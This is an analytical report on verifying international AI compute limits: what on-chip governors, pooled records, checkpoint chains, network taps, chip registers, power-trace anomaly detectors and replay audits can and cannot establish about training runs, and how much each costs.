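Connecting the 12,500 chips in one data centre with the other 87,500 in the same run requires comparing records from several places. The table below sorts the facts a verdict may depend on by how well a governor could establish them with full access to its own chip and nothing else.

| Fact | On one chip | What the local record contains |
|---|---|---|
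| Operations done | Measured | An exact count if the governor logs kernels, a loose bound if it only measures power |
| Memory used | Measured | The amount in use, though not always what it holds |
| Weights changed | Measured | Hashes of the stored weights before and after a step |
| Training or inference | Inferred with error | Gradients, weight updates, and patterns of power and memory use |
| Model size | Inferred with error | An exact count if the whole model is on the chip, otherwise usually a lower bound |
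| Number of chips in the run | Inferred with error | Traffic with the chips in the same group |
| Starting checkpoint | Unavailable | A hash of the weights the chip loaded, but not their history |
| Total compute of the run | Unavailable | The chip's own share |
| Origin of the data | Unavailable | The data, but not where it came from |
| Destination of the outputs | Unavailable | The next device on the wire |
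| Purpose | Unavailable | Nothing reliable |
| Whether unmonitored chips exist | Unavailable | Nothing |

Even the "measured" rows describe a governor that nobody has built. Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototype of an on-chip compute meter.

Each fact unavailable to the chip could come from at least one outside source, but a governor that used such a source would have to rely on more than its own sensors.

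| Fact | Possible source | What the governor would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | A chain of checkpoint fingerprints | That each checkpoint came from the one before it, and that the chain starts at random weights |
| Total compute of the run | Records from other governors | The other governors, and the method of assigning records to runs |
| Origin of the data | Network taps and company documents | That no data arrived by another route, and that the documents are genuine |
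| Destination of the outputs | Network taps and records from the receiving chips | That the taps cover every way out |
| Purpose | Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers | People's honesty and judgement |
| Whether unmonitored chips exist | A register of chips, inspectors and satellites | Factory records, and the search for chips that are older than the register |

### Pooling records

Suppose six H100s each train for 87 days at 40% of their top speed. Each governor records 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a third of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. If the governors send signed totals to a common pool, the sum is 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, well over the threshold. But the sum is meaningful only if all six chips trained the same model.

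| What the six chips were doing | Compute per run (FLOP) | Runs over 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate runs | 3 × 10^21 each | None |
| Two runs of three chips | 9 × 10^21 each | None |
| A run of four chips and a run of two | 1.2 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^21 | One |
| One run of six chips | 1.8 × 10^22 | One |

Because the six records are identical in every row, an operator could claim that the chips belonged to two runs of three chips each, whether or not they did. The pool therefore needs better evidence than a run name the operator chose.

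The governors could collect that evidence themselves. Petrie and Aarne want them to communicate over authenticated links, so that each can confirm which device sent it data. Joining the records of every pair of chips that shared gradients or weights would gather the records of a whole run, even if most of its chips never contacted each other directly. Joining records based on other traffic would be misleading, because chips from unrelated runs may exchange data with the same storage server.

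The pool must also count each record only once. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^22 FLOP, fine-tunes two copies with 10^21 FLOP each, and then averages the copies into one model. Each copy has a history of 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, but the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^22, not 2.2 × 10^22.

Cloud companies already collect part of the data for such a pool, because they record chip-hours and network use for billing. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as deployable today. But each company's records cover only its own machines, so nobody adds up the work of a customer who rents from several companies.

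A verifier can sometimes set an upper limit on the size of a run without sorting the records into runs. In the "compute accounting" that Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre's operator accounts for what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A thousand H100s provide 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours at full speed with 16-bit arithmetic, so the operator could rule out a run of that size by accounting for 61% of the total. To rule out a run of 10^22 FLOP, the operator would have to account for 99.6%. The requirement is stricter in practice, because unexplained hours from other months and other data centres could be combined into one run.

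### Checkpoint chains

Pooling covers chips that work at the same time, but a model's training may also include work from earlier months. A record for each period of training could contain hashes of the weights at the start and end, and the FLOP in between. If the ending hash in one record matches the starting hash in another, a verifier can join the records and add up the compute.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how this might work on real chips. The chip's firmware pauses the work at random moments, so the operator can't prepare, then hashes the weights in memory and stores the hash. In a large run, each hash covers only one chip's shard of the model, so the verifier can't use it by itself.

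The operator therefore has to keep a training transcript of the data, the settings and a series of full checkpoints, and show that the shard fits into it. The verifier repeats the training between a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and checks that the results are close to the recorded ones. The two sets of results won't normally match exactly, because small differences in how hardware rounds numbers accumulate.

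The chain also needs a beginning that the verifier can check. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a seed. Otherwise, an operator could report one long run as several short ones. Existing models have no such chain, so a treaty would need a list of their fingerprints, with an estimate of the compute used to train each model.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that logging weights on the chip would take one to five years to develop. Verifying transcripts may be a bigger obstacle. Other researchers have published attacks on early methods of doing this, and Shavit leaves designing a secure and efficient method as an open problem.

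The scheme also depends on the classification it is meant to support. The firmware should log weights when a chip is training, but Shavit saw no straightforward way to distinguish training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling. Shavit concluded that some chips would have to be exempt from logging until someone found a way to tell them apart. The classifiers from 2026 would help in cooperative data centres, but their error rates are still too high to determine reliably whether every chip is training.

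### Network taps

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that records what enters and leaves a cluster through its connections to the outside world. The device hashes the contents of all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the original data. Months later, the verifier can choose some of the hashes and require the operator to submit the originals to a secure facility for checking. The operator cannot substitute other data, because it would not match the hashes.

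Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive glass splitter divides the light in the outgoing fibre into two copies, so the operator receives the same signal as the verifier and can confirm that it contains only correct hashes. Another component overwrites the free fields in packet headers with random numbers so that the operator can't hide messages there. To generate these numbers, each side commits to a secret number, both reveal them, and the device combines the two.

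The taps provide only indirect evidence of where data came from. They hash groups of packets, not files, so the same text may produce different hashes when it leaves one cluster and enters another. To connect the two transfers, someone would have to compare the originals.

The taps also don't detect computation that stays inside the cluster. They are meant to stop its results from leaving unnoticed, but they wouldn't fully do that yet. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could still leak about 40 megabits a second past the device, enough to move a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Most of this capacity would disappear if a verifier could repeat the operator's inference exactly, which recent work suggests is possible.

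Guards and sensors would have to ensure that data can leave the building only through the tapped cables. The researchers have simulated the traffic processing in software, but they have not yet tested the design in hardware.

### Registers and inspectors

None of these methods covers chips that the verifier doesn't know about. Shavit proposes a directory of who owns each AI chip, starting at the factory. This is realistic for new chips because fewer than two dozen facilities could make advanced enough chips in 2023. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations.

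Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace many of the others, leaving around a million untraced. Most of that million are probably in ordinary use, but a million chips as fast as the H100, running at 40% of top speed, could perform 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours.

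Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In the study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with about 1,000 H100s could reach the 10^24 FLOP threshold for the draft treaty's ban in about a month. Satellites are therefore better suited to enforcing a high threshold than a low one.

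Inspectors can check serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the stored hashes. They don't have to inspect every chip, because a large run leaves evidence on many of them. Shavit calculated that inspecting about 232,000 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching any run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end, assuming ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. That would take 232 inspectors if each can check 1,000 chips a year, compared with the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would require about ten times as many inspections.

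People are also the best source of information about a workload's purpose. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking a wide range of claims, partly because earlier agreements have used them.

A governor can't check by itself whether the register of chips is complete. At most, it can help show that no registered chips took part in a forbidden run.

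### Rules that a chip could apply by itself

Regulators could avoid many of these difficulties by writing rules about quantities that a chip can measure, because a verifier can apply such rules without deciding what counts as training. Some rules for groups of chips already work this way. Ansari notes that Executive Order 14110 required reporting for clusters with speeds above 10^20 operations per second and network links above 100 gigabits per second. The draft treaty would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

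The equivalent for one chip would be a computing allowance. Ansari describes a design in which thousands of small circuits across the chip count down the allowance as the chip works and require a new licence when it runs out. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100.

If each chip were allowed 10^21 FLOP every 30 days, an H100 summarising a company's archives with an existing model at half its top speed would use up its allowance after 23 days, although the draft treaty permits this work. But 20,000 chips that each contributed 5 × 10^20 FLOP to one training run would use only half their allowance and together reach 10^25 FLOP, ten times the treaty's limit. Lowering the allowance would stop more inference, and raising it would permit larger training runs.

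A limit on link traffic comes closer to what distinguishes training, and Scher and Thiergart consider it especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other, but their connection to the outside is only fast enough for text. Such a limit would also stop a permitted climate simulation that needed a thousand closely connected chips. It might miss training runs that communicate rarely. However, Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the exchanges in one such run, and those would have exceeded a strict limit.

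Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers bandwidth caps likely to be ineffective, but is discussing hidden sites with ordinary internet connections, which a regulator can't feasibly restrict. Scher and Thiergart have in mind declared data centres, where inspectors can check the cables. A cap could therefore work in inspected data centres without affecting hidden sites.

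Rahman calculates that training spread over many small sites could exceed every current or proposed compute threshold, even if each site stayed below the size at which the draft treaty requires registration. Rahman recommends tracking chips and adding a memory limit to the registration rule. Spreading out a run makes it less efficient, so the operator needs more chips, and a register that covers most of the world's chips makes the extra chips harder to obtain.

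A memory limit would also apply to companies that need a lot of memory only to run a large model. This matters less if exceeding the limit triggers registration rather than a ban, since the company would only have to fill in a form or accept a visit. Such rules are therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for deciding who has broken an agreement.

### Where to put the judgement

Petrie and colleagues would put as much of the judgement as possible on the chip, where the governor can keep sensitive details private and block a forbidden job before it finishes. They argue that blocking is important against actors whom punishment doesn't deter, such as terrorist organisations or very powerful states. An audit can't block a run, because by the time it finds an illegal one, the model may already exist and its owner may have copied it.

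The opposite approach is to have trusted devices only capture evidence and to evaluate it elsewhere. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a complete system of this kind. Simple taps record hashes of the traffic, and random samples are evaluated later in a sealed environment inside the operator's data centre. The operator, the verifier and a third party each supply a computer for this environment, and a result can leave only if all three computers produce it.

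Cankaya mainly argues that rival states can't verify each other's complex chips. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the doping of its silicon. This adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. A device that judges AI workloads would be far more complicated than one that computes hashes.

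Keeping the evidence also lets a verifier re-examine it under new rules or with better software. The operator has to commit to its records before it knows how anyone will test them. Cankaya's system could also use existing hardware. By contrast, Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in governors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier development, and they suggest retrofits as a faster alternative.

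Sampling would keep the cost of evaluation low. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a verifier checks 300 records and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are false. But for a cluster of 100,000 H100s running all year at 40% of top speed, 1% of the work is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Ruling out 10^24 FLOP with the same confidence would take about 3,800 checks, still a small number for a cluster of this size, assuming that all records represent equal amounts of work and that the verifier never misses a false record it checks.

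The draft leaves several problems open. Training would need taps either around the entire cluster or on the much faster links inside it. A record may fail a check because of cheating or a random hardware error, and the two sides would need an agreed way to find out which. The system also requires continuous physical monitoring of the data centre, which on-chip judgement is partly meant to replace.

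The two approaches can be similar. In the design that Petrie and Aarne recommend for stronger guarantees, the trusted processor controls the accelerator's data connection, possibly as part of its network card, and doesn't have to rely on what happens inside the accelerator. This makes it similar to a tap that can block traffic. Such a processor could enforce a limit on operations or link traffic by itself. To enforce a limit on a whole run, it would need information from other devices and people, and it could block the wrong job if that information was false.

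## Checking a declared workload instead of classifying an unknown one

A governor can use outside information that might be false, as long as it can check that information against its own record. The most obvious source is the operator, which already knows what each of its chips is running. Suppose a rule requires the operator to declare every job, for example that a certain chip will generate text with a certain model until Friday. The governor then only has to check whether its record fits the declaration, rather than work out what an unknown record means.

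A declaration can provide information that the hardware lacks, by naming the model, the program, the data and the run that the job belongs to. The verifier can then work out what the record should look like if the declaration is true. Any undeclared work breaks the rule, whether or not it is training, so the detector no longer has to classify the hard cases. Regulators still have to resolve those cases when they decide which declarations to accept.

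*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets two requirements for such a system. Running the declared workload must produce the claimed results, and the operator must have no practical way to produce a convincing declaration without running the workload. Possible checks range from comparing sensor readings to repeating part of the computation.

### Comparing current with recordings of permitted work

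Scher and Thiergart suggested that a verifier with temporary access to the operator's hardware could record permitted workloads and later flag activity that doesn't match the recordings. In November 2026 Kimpson published what appears to be the first test of this idea with a sensor outside the chip. A probe clamped to the power cable of one H200 took about 200,000 readings a second and recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million weights.

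The detector was a one-class model, trained only on recordings of permitted work (generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle). It repeatedly splits the recordings at random values of randomly chosen features. A recording unlike the others ends up alone after few splits and gets a high score. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of a separate set of permitted recordings exceeded it.

The detector had no examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference. The episodes lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. An alarm was already active when 47 of them began, probably because of the previous episode, so the median detection delay of 3.0 seconds covers only the other 141.

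The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised none in 28 minutes of text generation, which is too short a test to rule out a rate of about six an hour. The test day included no declared prompt-reading. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips.

The margin was also thin, with an alarm threshold of 0.629 and a lowest score of 0.658 for the hidden run that most resembled permitted work. When Kimpson recalculated the threshold from resampled recordings, it ranged from 0.545 to 0.641. None of the disguises was adapted to this detector, and the tests did not include the kind of disguise that had most reduced detection in earlier studies.

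An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, as the fine-tuning run with discarded updates showed. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

### Loud and silent failures

The check depends on the reference, which is the set of permitted recordings. Kimpson's reference had two parts, one for fitting the model and one for setting the threshold. Errors in the first part had different effects from errors in the second.

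When both parts contained only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because, although the monitor is useless, the verifier can see that something is wrong and record the missing workload.

The monitor failed silently when idle recordings were missing from the first part but present in the second. The model gave the unfamiliar idle recordings high scores, which raised the threshold to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training, but it also raised no alarms on permitted work, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

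A silent failure can happen without anyone cheating, but an operator could also cause one by training while the verifier records the reference. A small share of training in the reference was enough to hide some kinds of training later. Inspectors who compare nuclear warheads with a template have a similar problem, because they first have to establish that the template is genuine.

A verifier can test for silent failure by running known training on the chip and checking that the alarm goes off. The working monitor flagged every window in such a test, while the silent one described above flagged 0.17%. However, a monitor with a contaminated reference could still pass. One such monitor flagged over 99% of ordinary training but none of a disguised run. Kimpson therefore recommends using test runs that resemble permitted work as closely as hidden training might, and recording the reference in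 sessions when the operator cannot train.

### Comparing kernels with approved ones

A governor with access to the commands that reach the chip could hash each kernel's code before launch and look up the hash in a list of approved programs. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to check that a kernel also behaves as expected while it runs.

They first recorded performance counters during trusted runs to create a "golden" reference for each kernel. They then added a small marker function before and after every kernel, which left a recognisable trace in the counters. The markers show where each kernel starts and ends, and can encode details such as the input size so that the checking software can choose the right reference. The software compares each new trace with that reference and raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

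On two Nvidia GPUs, the system detected four kinds of attack with average detection rates of 95% to 100% and average false-alarm rates of 2% to 9%. One attack skipped a layer of an image classifier, which removed a kernel from the expected sequence. Results were worst for very short kernels, because the counters gave fewer than 20 readings for some of them. The false-alarm rate for one sorting program was 25%. Other kernels running at the same time also made the traces less similar to their references.

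Almusaddar and colleagues also designed an on-chip checking circuit that could stop a kernel that departed from its reference. It comes close to the governor that a treaty would need, but it has been tested only in simulation, on a model of a 2010 graphics card. In that simulation, it slowed six small programs by an average of 4.6%, and it would have added about 0.03% to the chip's area.

The system was designed to protect an honest owner from an outside attacker. Under a treaty, the operator might write the kernels, insert the markers and supply the trusted runs. The markers would then be part of the declaration and would have to be checked against the counters.

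Even a perfect match would show only that approved code ran as expected. Any list of approved kernels that permits inference has to include matrix multiplication, and the same kernel can compute an output or a weight gradient. Approving whole sequences of kernels would be stricter, since an inference program contains no optimizer update. But the same approved inference program can serve customers or generate answers for reinforcement learning, and the same approved fine-tuning program can run for far longer than the operator declared, or on a model the rule forbids. A verifier would therefore also have to check the weights, the data and the number of steps.

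### Replaying sampled steps

Repeating part of the declared computation tests those facts more directly. Shavit first proposed this approach for AI agreements in 2023, combining replay of a training transcript with weight hashes stored by the chip. Replay can show that the transcript describes valid training, but the stored hashes are needed to connect it to a particular chip.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, built a system of this kind for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. It has no special hardware and works as follows:

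1. The company records a hash of every training step and saves a full checkpoint every few steps.
2. When training ends, it seals the records so that it can't change them.
3. Only then does the auditor choose steps at random.
4. The auditor loads the checkpoint before each chosen step, repeats the training up to that step and compares the results.

The checkpoint has to include everything that affects the next step, such as the optimizer's averages, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data.

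Xia and colleagues tested the system on a model with 7 billion weights, planting three violations in 100 training steps. The auditor drew ten steps, accepted the first seven it checked and rejected the eighth. That step's record gave the size of the weight update as zero, but the replay gave about 0.085. The audit took 145 seconds, and the training took 363.

A few checks are unlikely to find a rare violation. If an auditor checks ten of 200 steps, the chance of picking a single false step is 5%, and of picking at least one of ten is 41%. Concentrating checks on steps with unusual losses or update sizes reduced audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the company had used the wrong learning rate, but increased it by 38% when the company had skipped updates. The number of checks in these tests was based on knowledge of the planted violations, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

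A limit on training compute needs less precision than this, because a few false steps make little difference to the total. The model with 8 billion weights needs 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If its training has a million equal steps, replaying 300 of them is enough to limit false steps to about 1% with 95% confidence. The replay takes about 61 chip-hours on H100s at full speed, compared with about 200,000 for the whole run.

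Storage makes this harder. A full checkpoint of this model takes 96 gigabytes, so saving one at every step would require 96 petabytes. Saving one every 100 steps reduces this to just under 1 petabyte, but the verifier then has to replay about 50 steps on average to reach a randomly chosen step. The 300 checks then take about 3,060 chip-hours, or 1.5% of the run.

### Getting the same numbers twice

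An honest replay may not match the original because computers round their results, so the order of addition can change the total. In 16-bit arithmetic, 65,504 − 65,504 + 1 equals 1 if the chip does the subtraction first. If it adds −65,504 and 1 first, the result rounds back to −65,504 and the total is 0. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) found that Nvidia's A100 generation adds 16 products in two groups of eight, while the H100's generation adds all 16 at once. Two chips can therefore disagree slightly even if both work perfectly.

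If a verifier accepts small differences, a dishonest operator can hide small changes within that margin. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which studies companies that promise to add privacy-protecting noise during training, treats this margin as a weakness. Its system keeps a running total of the differences it has tolerated, so that many small ones can't add up unnoticed.

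Other researchers have tried to make the results match exactly, and their methods differ in who bears the cost.

| Method | Cost to the operator | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable kernels (Xia and colleagues) | Training takes 13% to 50% longer for a 7-billion-weight model | The same type of chip and the same software |
| One fixed order of operations on all hardware (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*) | About five times the compute | Almost any modern GPU or processor |
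| Simulating a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor (Badash and colleagues) | Almost none | A great deal of time |

Xia and colleagues used repeatable kernels to reproduce 2,100 training steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, went further and pretrained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100s so that anyone can replay any step on a single machine, even an Apple laptop. They fixed the order of the additions inside each kernel, the order of the training data and the order in which chips combined their gradients. A fivefold increase in compute would be hard for a frontier developer to accept, since a 90-day run would take 15 months on the same chips.

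The simulation matched real GPUs on all 100,000 small matrix products in its main tests. But it takes about 47 seconds to multiply two 4,096-row matrices as an H100 would, while the H100 itself needs a seventh of a millisecond. It also covers only matrix multiplication so far, so a verifier could use it to settle a dispute over one operation but not to replay a training step.

Replay can also test declared inference. A model's answers may change with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the number of requests the chip processes together. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes kernels that gave identical results for a model's linear layers on three generations of Nvidia chips in every case tested. Such kernels would let a verifier check those layers on a different type of chip from the operator's.

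### What a passed check leaves open

These checks all test a claim about a particular workload. A chip can pass them and still run something else when it would otherwise be idle, and other chips may be running workloads that nobody has declared.

| Check | What the chip provides | What the declaration provides | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | Its current, measured from outside | A list of permitted workloads to record | That work resembling the recordings is the declared work |
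| Known code | Kernel code and counter readings | Which approved program is running | The purpose of the program, and its data and weights |
| Replay | Hashes of its weights at random moments | Code, data, settings and checkpoints | The steps nobody replayed, and any work outside the transcript |

A declaration also makes it easier to limit spare capacity, because a verifier that has replayed a job knows how long it should take and how much energy it should use. This is why the bound on hidden work in Kimpson, Baker and Graham's power study fell sharply when the verifier could rerun the declared work at a known clock speed.

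Showing that a developer did not carry out a forbidden run is harder, because the compute accounting must cover the full capacity of its data centres. Petrie and colleagues add that the operator of a simulation centre could use the same method to show that its chips did no AI work in a given month. Both claims depend on a complete list of chips.

### The price of a declaration

Checking whether a workload resembles a recorded reference reveals little about the operator's work while the check runs, but the reference must be constantly updated. Kimpson's reference took about 1.4 hours of recording for three workloads of one model on one chip. When the reference left out prompt-reading, the detector flagged all prompt-reading. A company that serves dozens of models under changing demand would have far more to record, and Kimpson did not test how the effort grows or whether a reference from one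 chip works on another.

References also go out of date. A reference based on about four minutes of text generation from a single day flagged 29% of the same work on other days. The main reference, which combined recordings from several days, flagged only 0.6% of text generation on the test day. Kernel references can go out of date too, because a software update can change which kernels a model uses.

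Replay needs no reference recordings, so a developer can try a new optimizer and declare it the same day, provided it keeps the code and checkpoints. However, the auditor in Xia and colleagues' system has access to the model, the checkpoints and the sampled training data, which are the secrets an AI company most wants to protect. Scher and Thiergart would therefore carry out the replay in a data centre that both sides trust.

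The replay can also stay on the operator's premises. In Ge and colleagues' system, a protected program on the server's main processor repeats a random share of the GPUs' work and signs the result, so the verifier never sees the data. This made training 4.4% to 14.9% slower, whereas doing all the training on the protected processor made it at least eight times slower. The verifier must still trust the processor's protections against physical attack. Cryptographic proofs would remove that need, but the same paper reports that they can multiply the resources needed for training by more than 1,000, even for a model with 10 million weights.

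A verifier could limit its use of replay by monitoring current continuously and demanding a transcript only after an alarm or when a random draw selects the chip. This would work best in a data centre that runs a few approved models for months, such as those the draft treaty would still allow. A research cluster that changes its programs every day would produce frequent alarms, so the verifier would have to rely mainly on replay.
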